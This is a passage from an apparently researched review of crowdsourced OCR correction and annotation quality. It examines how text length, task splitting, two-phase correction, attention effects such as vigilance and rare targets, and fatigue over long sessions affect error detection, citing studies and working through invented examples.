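- single sentences in two phases take 15 minutes and lose 60%
- paragraphs in two phases take 25 minutes and lose 70%

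Articles took the least time to correct, while paragraphs gave the highest quality. Sentences gave the best balance of quality and time, with 4 percentage points of improvement per minute against 3 for articles and 2.8 for paragraphs. A requester who needs the last 10 points has to pay for another 10 minutes of work. This balance leaves out money, though, which could change it. Cutting an article into sentences multiplies the number of tasks, so a requester who pays a minimum fee for each one might find paragraphs cheaper.

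### What a net score can hide

Suissa and colleagues devised new measures for the crowd experiment. In two later papers on training neural networks to correct Hebrew newspapers, *Optimizing the Neural Network Training for OCR Error Correction* and *Toward a Period-Specific Optimized Neural Network for OCR Error Correction* (2023), they give a formula for measuring improvement. The crowd experiment may have used a different formula, but any measure of net improvement raises similar problems.

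The formula measures net improvement in characters. It counts errors by the Levenshtein distance from the trusted version, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. A correction that adds more errors than it removes scores zero.

Counting by character gives more credit for a wrong correction than counting by word does. "Sotde" is two substitutions away from "woide". If a worker changes it to "wide", which is one insertion away, the distance falls from 2 to 1 and the score is 50%. Counted by word, the improvement is zero. If the worker also changes "hoigh" to "high", the character distance returns to 2 and the score falls to zero.

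A score of 50% could therefore mean that a worker fixed half of the wrong characters and missed the rest, or that the worker attempted every word and got each one half right. More readers would help with misses, while wrong corrections require a better image or a vote. For this reason, Suissa and colleagues also report word error rates, which count a partly repaired word as wrong.

Setting negative scores to zero hides cases where correction made a text worse. In the 2023 paper, about 49% of the words in the test newspapers were correct before correction, but fewer than 42% were correct after Google Docs' spellchecker had processed the text. The spellchecker still scored about zero, although the character error rates imply a net improvement of roughly −16%. Applying the rule to each text before averaging also makes the average too high. If one text improves by 40% and another gets 40% worse,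 the average should be zero, but the formula gives 20%. This would make an arrangement with erratic workers look better than it was. It probably inflates scores more for single-pass proofing than for two-phase correction, because one overeager person can alter the whole text in a single pass.

The researchers then used what they had learned to collect a set of corrected Hebrew newspapers. Seventy-five students corrected 150 articles, and Suissa reports that they contributed 15 times as much as the neural network. The network scored 5.4% in the later papers, so if the thesis used the same score, the students removed about 80% of the errors. An expert double-checked the students' corrections before the researchers used them as a trusted version.

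The researchers chose students partly because Mechanical Turk did not offer Hebrew, according to the 2023 paper, and because correcting a large archive on a paid platform is expensive.

### Whole documents and single words

Other OCR projects have given people much more or much less text than a paragraph and still achieved high accuracy. In *Crowdsourcing the OCR Ground Truth*, Clematide, Furrer and Volk describe Kokos, a website where volunteers corrected the nineteenth-century yearbooks of the Swiss Alpine Club. The volunteers saw full documents and corrected them word by word. Nguyen and colleagues report that the volunteers corrected more than 180,000 characters on 21,247 pages in about seven months, with a word accuracy of 99.7%. That is only eight or nine characters per page, so the text was probably quite clean to begin with.

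Digitalkoot instead presented single words in simple games. It attracted 4,768 players and achieved a word accuracy above 99%. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that it could correct real-word errors, because players never saw the words on either side.

The old version of reCAPTCHA, a test that websites used to keep out automated programs, also worked with single words. A visitor typed two words from images. One had a known answer, which the system used to check that the visitor was human. The other came from a scanned document, and the system settled its spelling by majority vote among many visitors. Word accuracy was 99.1%, compared with 83.5% for standard OCR on the same articles, which means about 95% fewer errors.

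These projects show that crowds can produce very accurate text from both whole documents and isolated words. But their texts, volunteers and checks differ, so their scores don't establish which length is best. Much of reCAPTCHA's accuracy must have come from having several people read each word. A staged method has the same advantage over a single reader, which complicates any comparison between the two.

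### Three people reading separately or in stages

Two-phase correction needs at least two people for each text, while single-pass correction needs one. If two-phase correction does better, the reason may be the extra people rather than the separate phases.

Several single-pass readers can together find most of the errors in a text. If three readers each detect 60% of the errors independently, the probability that all three miss a given error is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, so together they detect about 94%. But their false alarms also add up, and someone has to merge three edited copies that conflict in places.

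The next table compares the two methods on an invented text of 1,000 words, 50 of them wrong. In the single-pass version, each reader finds 30 of the errors, corrects nine-tenths of those properly and changes 5 words that were already right. In the two-phase version, two people each mark 30 of the errors and 5 correct words, and a third person makes the corrections. The third person also corrects nine-tenths of the marked errors properly, and recognises half of the wrongly marked words as correct and leaves them alone.

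| Arrangement | Errors detected | Fixed correctly | Introduced | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 30 | 27 | 5 | 44% |
| Three readers, keeping every edit | 47 | 42 | 15 | 54% |
| Three readers, keeping edits that two agree on | 32 | 28 | 0 | 56% |
| Two finders and one fixer | 42 | 38 | 5 | 66% |

The three separate readers detect the most errors but don't produce the best text. Keeping every edit introduces 15 new errors. Accepting only edits that two readers agree on removes almost all of those, but also loses most of the extra detection. The two-phase version replaces one reader with a person who rechecks every doubtful word.

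Which method is better depends partly on how many correct words workers change. If each reader changed only 2 correct words instead of 5, keeping every edit would give a net improvement of 72%, the same as the two-phase version. If they changed even fewer, correcting three separate copies would give the larger improvement.

Groups of real readers detect fewer errors than multiplying their individual miss rates predicts. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, gave 34 accounting and finance students a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The average student corrected 58% of them. The researchers then combined the results of every possible group of three students and counted the errors that at least one member had corrected. The average group corrected 81%, compared with the 93% expected if the students had missed errors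 independently of one another.

*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes two earlier studies with similar shortfalls. In Panko's 1999 study, people inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met in teams of three to pool their results and look for more errors. In 1997, Johnson and Tjahjono compared individuals with teams.

| Study | One person | Three people | Three people if independent |
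|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop and McDaid | 58% | 81% | 93% |
| Panko | 63% | 83% | 95% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono | 23% | 44% | 54% |

Bishop and McDaid averaged over every possible group, so the shortfall must come from differences between the errors, not from an unlucky mix of strong and weak students. Pooling helps most with errors that about half of the students catch, and does little for errors that nearly everyone misses. Spelling mistakes and other clerical errors were the extreme case, as the students corrected only 11% of them and showed little interest in looking for them. Allowing for the different success rates of the four error types lowers the predicted 93% to about 89%. The remaining 8 points of the shortfall must come from some errors being harder than others of the same type.

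If error detection works the same way in text as in spreadsheets, three readers who each detect about 60% of errors should therefore detect a little over 80% together. With 82% detection and 5 false alarms each, the three readers in the invented example would achieve a net improvement of only 44% if the requester kept every edit. One reader achieves the same improvement for a third of the price. The two finders would also lose some detection, but less than the three readers would.

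A formula in Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet that referred to the wrong cell on another worksheet shows why a separate Fix stage can be worth having. Of the 13 professionals in the study, 5 corrected the formula and 6 noticed the error but made a change that was still wrong. Having more people look for the error would have helped little, because 11 of the 13 had already found it. A requester who merged their edits would have had to choose among more wrong answers than right ones.

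The abstracts don't say how many people worked on each text, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the OCR experiment. If each text had one finder and one fixer, the fixer found no further errors, since a fixer corrects what the finder has marked. The better quality on paragraphs would then come from the division of labour itself. If several finders read each paragraph, part of the gain came from pooling what they found. Extra people can't explain why two-phase correction did worse than single-pass proofing on whole articles, however, because it needed at least as many people there.

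### Smaller pieces for the same person

Another way to separate the effect of task size from the effect of the number of people is to have one person do the entire task, either whole or in pieces. Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) did this in *Break It Down* with 110 online workers in the United States, each paid $3. Of these, 42 did arithmetic, 28 did sorting and 40 did transcription.

In the arithmetic task, people added up the ten prices on a receipt. In the split version, they saw one price at a time and added it to a running total. In the sorting task, people ordered seven lines of ten numbers by how many odd numbers each line contained. In the split version, they compared two lines at a time and the computer worked out the order. In the transcription task, people transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook of Aesop's fables, either as one clip or as five clips cut at natural pauses.

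Each person did the assigned kind of task four times in random order, whole and in pieces, each with and without interruptions. The interruptions were small sums that blocked the screen about every ten seconds until the person solved them.

People made fewer errors on all three tasks when the work was split into pieces. From their statistical model, Cheng and colleagues roughly estimate that the chance of a wrong total on an uninterrupted receipt was 10% when the task was done whole and 5% when it was done in pieces. Working in pieces usually took longer. The researchers say that uninterrupted arithmetic took about 42 seconds longer in pieces, although the same model implies about 19. Even so, when asked which version was easier, an average of 77% of participants chose the pieces, and participants also rated the pieces as less demanding on a standard mental workload questionnaire.

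Interruptions made no significant difference to the number of errors, but they slowed people down when the receipt was not split into pieces. Across the three tasks, there was weak evidence that interruptions slowed people more on whole tasks than on pieces, perhaps because someone working in pieces is never far from a natural stopping point.

Transcription was the only task that took about as long either way. Cheng and colleagues suspect that workers were already dividing the clip themselves. Workers started, paused or stopped it a median of 5.3 times when it was whole and 10.2 times when it was in pieces, which required at least ten clicks. They still made fewer errors when the researchers divided it for them.

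This is the closest of the three tasks to cutting an article into paragraphs, because the pieces contain the same material as the whole and require the same work. The other two tasks changed the method as well as the size. Someone who enters a running total after every price has less to remember, and someone who compares two lines at a time no longer needs a plan for sorting seven lines. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the better method rather than the smaller size.

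Cheng and colleagues suggest that clips of about six seconds were short enough to manage and long enough to keep their context. They also expect the advantage of splitting a task to disappear when the task is already small, such as sorting three lines. That fits the OCR experiment, where quality was higher with paragraphs than with articles or single sentences.

The experiment can't show whether one person should find errors and another fix them. The same person did every piece of a task, so nobody had to rely on someone else's marks or merge several versions. The participants also produced their own answers, whereas a corrector has to notice the few errors in a mostly correct text.

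## How text length affects attention within one task

Workers in the OCR experiment produced better text from paragraphs than from whole articles. Lapses of attention are the obvious explanation, and they can take several forms. Someone correcting a long text may notice less over time, overlook errors because they are rare, stop looking after finding one, or decide to skim. Psychologists have studied all of these, but mostly using clocks, X-rays and questionnaires rather than text correction, and not all of them imply that shorter texts are better.

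### Vigilance

In 1948 the psychologist N. H. Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock-like device and reported when its hand occasionally took a double step. They reported fewer double steps after the first half hour, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

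The effect of breaks supports splitting a text only if correcting it takes long enough for attention to decline. At 200 words a minute, half an hour of reading covers 6,000 words, while a 1,000-word article takes five minutes. Even a corrector working at half that speed would finish the article in ten minutes, long before the point at which Mackworth found a robust decline.

Vigilance tasks also differ from text correction in how long the material stays visible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that signals in vigilance experiments appear briefly, whereas a medical image stays in view until the expert moves on. Text also stays in view, so a corrector whose mind drifts for ten seconds can reread the line. *Effects of transcranial alternating current stimulation over right-DLPFC on vigilance tasks* gives teachers checking pupils' spelling as an everyday example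 of sustained attention, but only as an analogy, without measuring it. The vigilance decrement is therefore a weak explanation for errors made while correcting a single article, because the evidence for it comes from monitoring tasks.

Researchers also disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from everything else, or they may want more evidence before they report one. Two studies published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions, and Klein and Feltmate think the case for a loss of ability has weakened since. They add a third possibility, that people sometimes stop attending to the display altogether. In text correction, an instruction to mark anything doubtful might help a worker who had become reluctant to report errors, but it wouldn't help one who had stopped taking in the words.

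### Rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Some of these misses may come from people pressing the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) asked 20 people to look for a tool among other objects on 1,400 screens. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

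| Screens with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed the key for "absent". Someone correcting text can usually go back before submitting, so this kind of miss should matter less in proofreading. It could matter more if a website shows one sentence at a time and doesn't let workers go back.

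Haste can't be the whole explanation, because rarity also affects experts who work more slowly. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 cancer cases and 50 normal ones into a breast-screening service's ordinary work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in ordinary work, where cancer was rare, than in the session, where half the cases had it.

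*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not consistently decline. The average increase in reluctance is probably somewhat exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to have more extreme results. The increase was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Crowd workers seldom get such feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in many laboratory experiments.

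Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 online participants who each searched 1,420 screens for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the researchers accounted for mind wandering, the rarity of targets added little to their predictions of misses, though they still think rarity has some direct effect. The researchers didn't control when minds wandered, so tiredness or boredom could have caused both the wandering and the misses.

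None of these experiments used text, and it isn't obvious what "rare" should mean for errors in text. Suppose an article of 1,000 words has five errors scattered at random. If a requester cuts it into ten pieces of 100 words, about 41% of the pieces contain an error, but if the requester cuts it into 50 sentences, only about 10% do. Splitting a text could make people miss more errors if they respond to how often an item needs correcting, but it makes no difference if they respond to the number of errors per thousand words.

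Existing proofreading experiments don't isolate the effect of text length or of how rare the errors are. The companion to Mouthaan and Vitello's review covers 26 experiments, with texts of about 200 to over 1,500 words, one error in every 15 to 170 words, and time limits of 2 to 50 minutes. But the experiments compared proofreading on screen with proofreading on paper, and they differed from one another in too many ways for comparisons between them to show either effect.

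The rarity of a type of error may also matter. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-search game whose players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. By analogy, a corrector who has seen dozens of misspellings but no false dates may miss the first false date.

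### Stopping after the first error

Radiologists have suspected since the 1960s that finding one abnormality makes them more likely to miss another. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that a radiologist who has found something feels satisfied and stops looking. If text correctors did the same, they would miss a larger share of the errors in longer texts. A worker who stopped after one error would find half the errors in a paragraph with two, but only a tenth of those in an article with ten.

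Evidence is mixed on whether people stop searching early once they find a first target. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which radiologists spent as long on chest images with several abnormalities as on images with one. An eye-tracking experiment found that people rarely stopped immediately after finding a first target. But people who searched for less time after the first find, or who didn't expect a second target, were more likely to miss it.

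Two other explanations have support. Finding one target may lead people to look for similar ones, or it may take up memory and attention they need for the rest of the search. People missed fewer second targets when experimenters removed the first from the screen after it was found. Workers correcting text might benefit similarly from fixing an error at once instead of leaving it marked on the page, though that is speculation.

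Part of the effect may come from the way researchers calculate it. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) illustrates this with the example of searching a drawer for scissors and tape. Suppose people find the scissors 65% of the time and the tape 90% of the time, and finding one has no effect on finding the other. In 100 drawers containing both, they will on average find both items in 58.5 drawers and only the tape in 31.5. If they find the tape first in 80% of the drawers where they find both, that makes 46.8 drawers.

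The usual calculation takes the drawers where people found the tape first and measures how often they then found the scissors, which is 46.8 ÷ (46.8 + 31.5), or about 60%. The chance of finding the scissors appears to fall from 65% to 60% after people find the tape because the calculation leaves out the drawers where the scissors were so easy to see that people found them first. After Becker and colleagues corrected for this, the effect disappeared from two of their own data sets. It remained in a third, published by other researchers, but was smaller than first reported.

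The closest evidence from proofreading comes from the Soylent test, where four errors went uncorrected beside a more noticeable one, as the theory predicts. But this is a very small sample, and all four errors were in short highlighted patches, so they can't show whether people stop sooner in long texts.

### Settling for a good enough answer

Satisficing means settling for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. The survey researcher Jon Krosnick applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991, arguing that people are more likely to satisfice when a question is difficult, when they generally find such questions hard, and when they have little motivation. A long text seems likely to encourage satisficing when the worker is paid a fixed fee, since every extra minute of care lowers their hourly pay.

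Galesic and Bosnjak tested the effect of length in a web survey published in 2009. They told people the questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and varied the order of the question blocks so the same questions came early for some people and late for others. Fewer people started or finished when the stated time was longer. Answers to later questions were faster, shorter and more uniform. This is good evidence that effort falls within one long task, but most survey questions have no correct answer, so the study doesn't measure how many more mistakes people make. It also didn't test text correction.

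In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) asked crowd workers to read summaries of real scientific papers and decide whether each paper met a criterion, such as whether it involved technology for online social contact. Some workers saw plain text, while others saw highlights on passages that might help them decide.

One experiment used only long summaries, of roughly 360 words or more. Workers saw either six summaries on each of 6 pages or three on each of 12 pages. In the highlighted version, about five in six summaries had useful highlights.

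| Layout | Median accuracy, with or without highlights | Median time per summary, plain | Median time per summary, highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 pages of six | 67% | 23.4 seconds | 13.1 seconds |
| 12 pages of three | 67% | 31.5 seconds | 20.7 seconds |

Highlighting saved time but didn't improve accuracy. Doubling the number of summaries on a page didn't lower median accuracy, although workers spent less time on each summary. That comparison is unreliable because most people who opened the longer pages quit on the first page. Of the workers assigned to the plain version, 23% took the task, compared with 41% of those assigned to the highlighted version. The people who stayed were probably more committed than average, so longer pages may lower accuracy in a way that the remaining answers don't show.

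The times also show that workers were skimming. Someone who spends 23 seconds on 360 words covers more than 900 words a minute, several times normal reading speed. In an earlier experiment with 1,337 workers, people took only one to five seconds longer to decide on a long document than on a short one, even when it was more than three times as long. Compared with short documents, workers were more likely to make mistakes on medium-length ones but not on long ones. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people adapt to long documents, possibly by relying more on the highlights.

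Skimming can work for this kind of decision, because a single phrase may answer the question, but it works badly for correction, where an error can be anywhere. That may be why medium-length documents gave the worst results here, while paragraphs gave the best quality in the OCR experiment.

Relying on highlights also leads to worse answers when the highlights are misleading. On the same kind of decision, Ramírez and colleagues scored the crowd's combined answers from 0 to 1, using a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Without highlights, the crowd scored 0.72. On documents with misleading highlights, it scored between 0.18 and 0.55, depending on how many of the other documents had useful highlights. A finder's marks in two-phase correction are a kind of highlight, so bad marks might mislead a fixer in the same way.

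### What a short excerpt leaves out

A requester can reduce lost attention by cutting a text into smaller pieces, but workers can't detect some errors from a small piece alone. For example, if an article gives a town's population as 8,400 in its first paragraph and 4,800 in its sixth, a worker who sees only the sixth has no reason to change the number.

In proofreading experiments, knowing the wider text helped people find even spelling errors. According to *Proofreading familiar text*, people found errors faster and more accurately in passages they already knew, and familiarity with the individual words couldn't fully explain the benefit. The experiments varied familiarity, not length, so they are evidence that context helps but don't show how much of it a corrector needs.

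Mouthaan and Vitello tentatively suggest sending proofreaders shorter sections when a text is hard to check, or using software to hide all but a small part of it. They warn that limiting the visible text could create new problems, and say that all their suggestions need testing.

### An invented example of the trade-off

A simple calculation shows how lost attention and missing context can combine to make a medium length best. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a worker detects 80% of errors at the start of a text, and that this rate is multiplied by e^(−0.001) with each word, a fall of about 0.1% of its current value. The average detection rate over a text of L words is then

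80% × (1 − e^(−0.001L)) ÷ (0.001L)

This gives an average detection rate of 76% over 100 words and 51% over 1,000. By the last word of the longer text, the worker's detection rate has fallen to 29%.

Now suppose that half of the errors are recognisable on their own and the other half only if the piece contains a clue. Let the chance that it contains one be 1 − e^(−L/100), which rises quickly at first and then levels off as L grows.

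| Words in the piece | Detection if no error needs a clue | Chance that the piece contains the clue | Detection if half of the errors need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | 18% | 47% |
| 100 | 76% | 63% | 62% |
| 200 | 73% | 86% | 68% |
| 300 | 69% | 95% | 67% |
| 500 | 63% | 99% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 51% | Nearly 100% | 51% |

The best length in this example is between 200 and 300 words. It would be longer if attention faded more slowly, or if more of the errors depended on distant parts of the text. For plain misspellings it would be as short as possible.

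Splitting the article restores the 76% detection rate only if attention resets at the start of each piece. If one worker reads all ten 100-word pieces in a row and attention doesn't recover, average detection stays at 51%, even when no error requires a clue from another piece. If half of the errors require one, detection falls to 41%, which is worse than leaving the article whole. A requester can give the pieces to ten different people, but some of them may arrive tired from other tasks.

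There is some reason to expect attention to partly reset with each new piece. Short interruptions helped in the vigilance experiments, and people in Cheng and colleagues' transcription task made fewer errors when the same clip came in five pieces. Neither result comes from correcting text, though, and attention in this example fades far more steeply than the vigilance experiments would suggest for five minutes of reading. Fatigue that builds up over hours or weeks can affect a worker however short each piece is.

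### Long instructions are not long texts

One large study seems to suggest that longer tasks produce better work. Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics*, analysed 27 million pieces of work from a commercial crowdsourcing marketplace. They had no correct answers to check the work against, so they measured disagreement, the share of pairs of workers who gave different answers about the same item. Median disagreement was 0.147 for tasks with up to 466 words on the page and about a quarter lower, at 0.108, for tasks with more.

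The word count covers everything in the page's code, including the instructions and examples. A 600-word page might ask workers to label one photograph, while a 300-word page might contain a 250-word text and one line of instructions. Jain and colleagues think the longer pages had lower disagreement because they explained the work in more detail. In their example, a language task with 233 words had a disagreement of 0.26, and another with 6,072 words had a disagreement of 0.08. Across the marketplace, word count mattered most for tasks that asked workers to gather information, and made no significant difference for simple rating tasks.

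Nobody assigned the lengths at random, and requesters who write detailed instructions may also choose clearer questions. Disagreement also varied with the type of task. The median was 0.160 for tasks where workers typed an answer into a box and 0.102 for tasks without a text box, partly because any difference in wording counted as disagreement. Workers can also agree because they all missed the same thing.

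The marketplace result is therefore compatible with better correction of short texts. A requester could give a worker one paragraph to correct and a full page of instructions on what counts as an error, when to leave a doubtful word alone and how to handle old spellings. Workers who correct many paragraphs in a row need to read that page only once.

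## Whether quality falls over a long working session

Item length is how much a worker must read in one task, and session length is how long, or for how many tasks, the worker keeps going. A worker who corrects 50 paragraphs in a row has short items but a long session. Shorter items will help less if people get worse over hours or weeks of similar work. Two studies of data labelling reached opposite conclusions about whether this happens.

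### Stable accuracy over millions of short tasks

*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) analysed about nine million image annotations that Mechanical Turk workers produced over periods of three to nine months. Some workers wrote short descriptions of parts of a picture. Others wrote and answered questions about pictures, or checked batches of 50 such questions and answers. Each task took three or four minutes.

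The researchers took every worker who had completed a task at least 100 times and compared their accuracy at the start and end of their time on that task. A description or answer counted as accurate if most of the workers who checked it judged it true. A checker's vote counted as accurate if it matched the majority.

| Task | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
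| Descriptions | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The median worker in the first row spent about 23 hours describing images. Workers were so consistent that their average accuracy on their first five question-and-answer tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average. Five tasks contain 70 questions and answers and take about 20 minutes. Hata and colleagues tested the prediction only on question-and-answer tasks and on workers who completed at least 200 of them.

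Accuracy can miss a lack of effort here, because a lazy description can still be true. About 7% of the workers who described images and 2% of those who wrote questions relied on generic phrases that would suit almost any picture. Across all the long-term workers, the share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 82% to 78% in descriptions and from 61% to 54% in questions. Checkers also sped up, from 4.5 to 3.4 seconds per judgement.

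The study also measures change over a worker's whole time on a task, not over a single day. A worker who starts every day at 95% accuracy and falls to 85% by evening might average 90% every day, so a graph covering several months would look flat. The results are therefore good evidence against a decline that builds up from week to week, but weaker evidence against tiredness that disappears overnight.

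Stable accuracy over many short tasks is also weak evidence about attention within one long task. Someone who checks 50 answers in three minutes can soon quit at a natural stopping point, while someone reading a 5,000-word report has to keep going. If attention dipped in the last minute of every task and recovered at the start of the next, accuracy from task to task would still look stable.

### Falling agreement on Setswana tweets

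In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three undergraduates label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language that all three spoke natively. The students labelled each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After some training, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets.

Their kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The researchers used a version of kappa that treats all five labels as equally likely by chance, so these values mean that two students agreed on about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last. The largest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

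Neither speed nor tweet length explained much of the fall in agreement. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds in the sixth batch, but students sped up most in the second batch, while agreement was still high. They also spent about as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets (four to six words or word pieces) and 0.73 for those with 16 or more. Even the longest tweets are short, though, so these results don't show whether agreement would fall on paragraphs or articles.

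The students also repeated the same label in longer runs as the work went on. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

Some runs occur by chance, however. If the tweets come in random order and p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different labels, the average run length is about

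1 ÷ (1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …))

The final dataset is about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which by chance gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. A mix of 60%, 28% and 12% gives 1.8, so a shift towards one label could produce most of the increase. Such a shift might have come from tired students using "neutral" as a default, or from a change in the tweets.

Agreement varied most with the time between the first and last student's label on the same tweet.

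| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same tweets together online. But these figures don't show that the delay caused the disagreement. The average gap between the first and last label was less than a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh, so anything else that changed over those ten weeks could have produced the same pattern. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would be more informative, but the researchers compare them only across the whole dataset and from batch to batch.

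### Whether near-simultaneous labels were independent

A kappa of 0.98 is surprisingly high for a task in which the students often disagreed about what counted as negative. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who labelled a tweet within minutes of each other had similar energy levels and interpreted borderline cases in similar ways. They say that the students worked independently and could not see each other's labels, but the students could still have talked to each other.

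All three labels arrived within a minute for 901 tweets, and between a minute and an hour for only 120. Three students who started together but worked at their own pace should have labelled many tweets several minutes apart. If one takes 12 seconds per tweet and another takes 13, they will be a minute apart after 60 tweets. The students seem either to have kept almost the same pace or to have worked at quite different times.

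Workers can stay in step by waiting for each other, and those who do may also discuss the answers. The timestamps aren't enough to tell this apart from innocent explanations, such as many short sessions that began at the same moment or a quirk in how the platform recorded times.

If the students did confer, their agreement in the early batches overstates how reliable those labels are. Leaving out the tweets labelled within a minute lowers the overall kappa from 0.76 to about 0.68. The later decline would also partly reflect a switch from working together to working separately. Bringing annotators together would then raise agreement without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

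### How both results could be right

Mechanical Turk workers could stop whenever they liked, while the three students had to label every batch. Only about a quarter of the workers who described images reached 100 tasks, as did 5% or 6% in the other two groups. Those who reached 100 produced 66% to 95% of the annotations, so Hata and colleagues' finding covers most of the data but a minority of the workers. The comparison follows the same workers from start to end, so weaker workers leaving halfway can't explain the stable quality. But people who tired quickly may never have reached 100 tasks, and others could quit as soon as they noticed their work getting worse.

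Hata and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how readily people leave. They asked 1,134 workers to check image descriptions, and mixed in questions with known answers. Each worker's rating was the share of the last 30 such questions they had answered correctly. Some workers needed a rating of 96% to guarantee that their work would be accepted, while others needed 70%, and half of each group could see their rating.

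Average ratings were between 93% and 95% in all four groups, so workers didn't lower their effort to match the easier standard. Of the 267 who faced the harder standard of 96% and could see their rating, 200 stopped once it fell below 96% instead of trying to meet the standard. They weren't all poor workers, since a person who answers 95% of questions correctly has about a 45% chance of getting at least two out of 30 wrong and so falling below 96%.

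This stability may not hold for annotators who have quotas or deadlines. Mechanical Turk is no longer a guide to current working conditions, since Amazon scheduled its closure for 30 September 2026, according to TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years*.

The studies also used different measures. Agreement falls faster than accuracy, because two people usually disagree when either of them makes a mistake. If there were only two labels, every tweet had a right answer, and the students made mistakes independently, agreement of 94% would correspond to an accuracy of about 97%, and agreement of 68% to about 80%. A fall in accuracy from 97% to 80% is still much larger than the one Hata and colleagues found, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole difference.

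But the assumption that every tweet has a right answer is doubtful. When the researchers compared the students' labels in pairs, they found 1,448 cases where one student had chosen "negative" and the other "neutral". The next most common disagreement, between "positive" and "neutral", occurred 420 times. Abdulmumin and colleagues explain that political comments in Setswana are often indirect or ironic. Three careful people can gradually come to draw the line between bad news and a negative opinion in different places. People are much less likely to change their judgment of a description like "the zebras have stripes", which was one of those in Hata and colleagues' experiment.

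Pressure from the students' courses could explain both the lower agreement and the longer gaps between their labels, even if the labelling itself didn't tire them. They labelled the first three batches in March, during ordinary lectures. The fifth batch, in which agreement dropped most, coincided with tests and assignment deadlines at the end of the university's first quarter. Two of the students finished the seventh on 24 May, near the end of the semester.

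The study had only three students, so it can't show how common such a decline is. It does show that stable accuracy on simple image tasks doesn't guarantee stable labels on other tasks. Correcting OCR errors is probably closer to the image tasks, because workers can usually tell from the scan what the word should be. Judging style and choosing between two AI answers are probably closer to labeling the tweets.

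### Measuring annotator fatigue

There are few direct measurements of how much fatigue lowers quality. In *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated annotators with different moods and levels of tiredness to test whether a program could choose the best person for each item. Mortágua had no established figure for the effect of fatigue on annotation, so assumed losses of 2% and 4%. The program made fewer labelling errors when it took mood and fatigue into account, but this shows only that the information is useful if the assumptions are right.

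Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) give some evidence of decline within a single session in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. They reanalysed a dataset in which each annotator sorted 200 small images into ten categories, and found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves. These cases were selected and aren't typical. Someone whose true accuracy stayed at 90% would show such a drop by chance in about one session in 150, so a large dataset will contain a few even if nobody tires. Still, the cases are a reminder that passing attention checks doesn't guarantee steady work.

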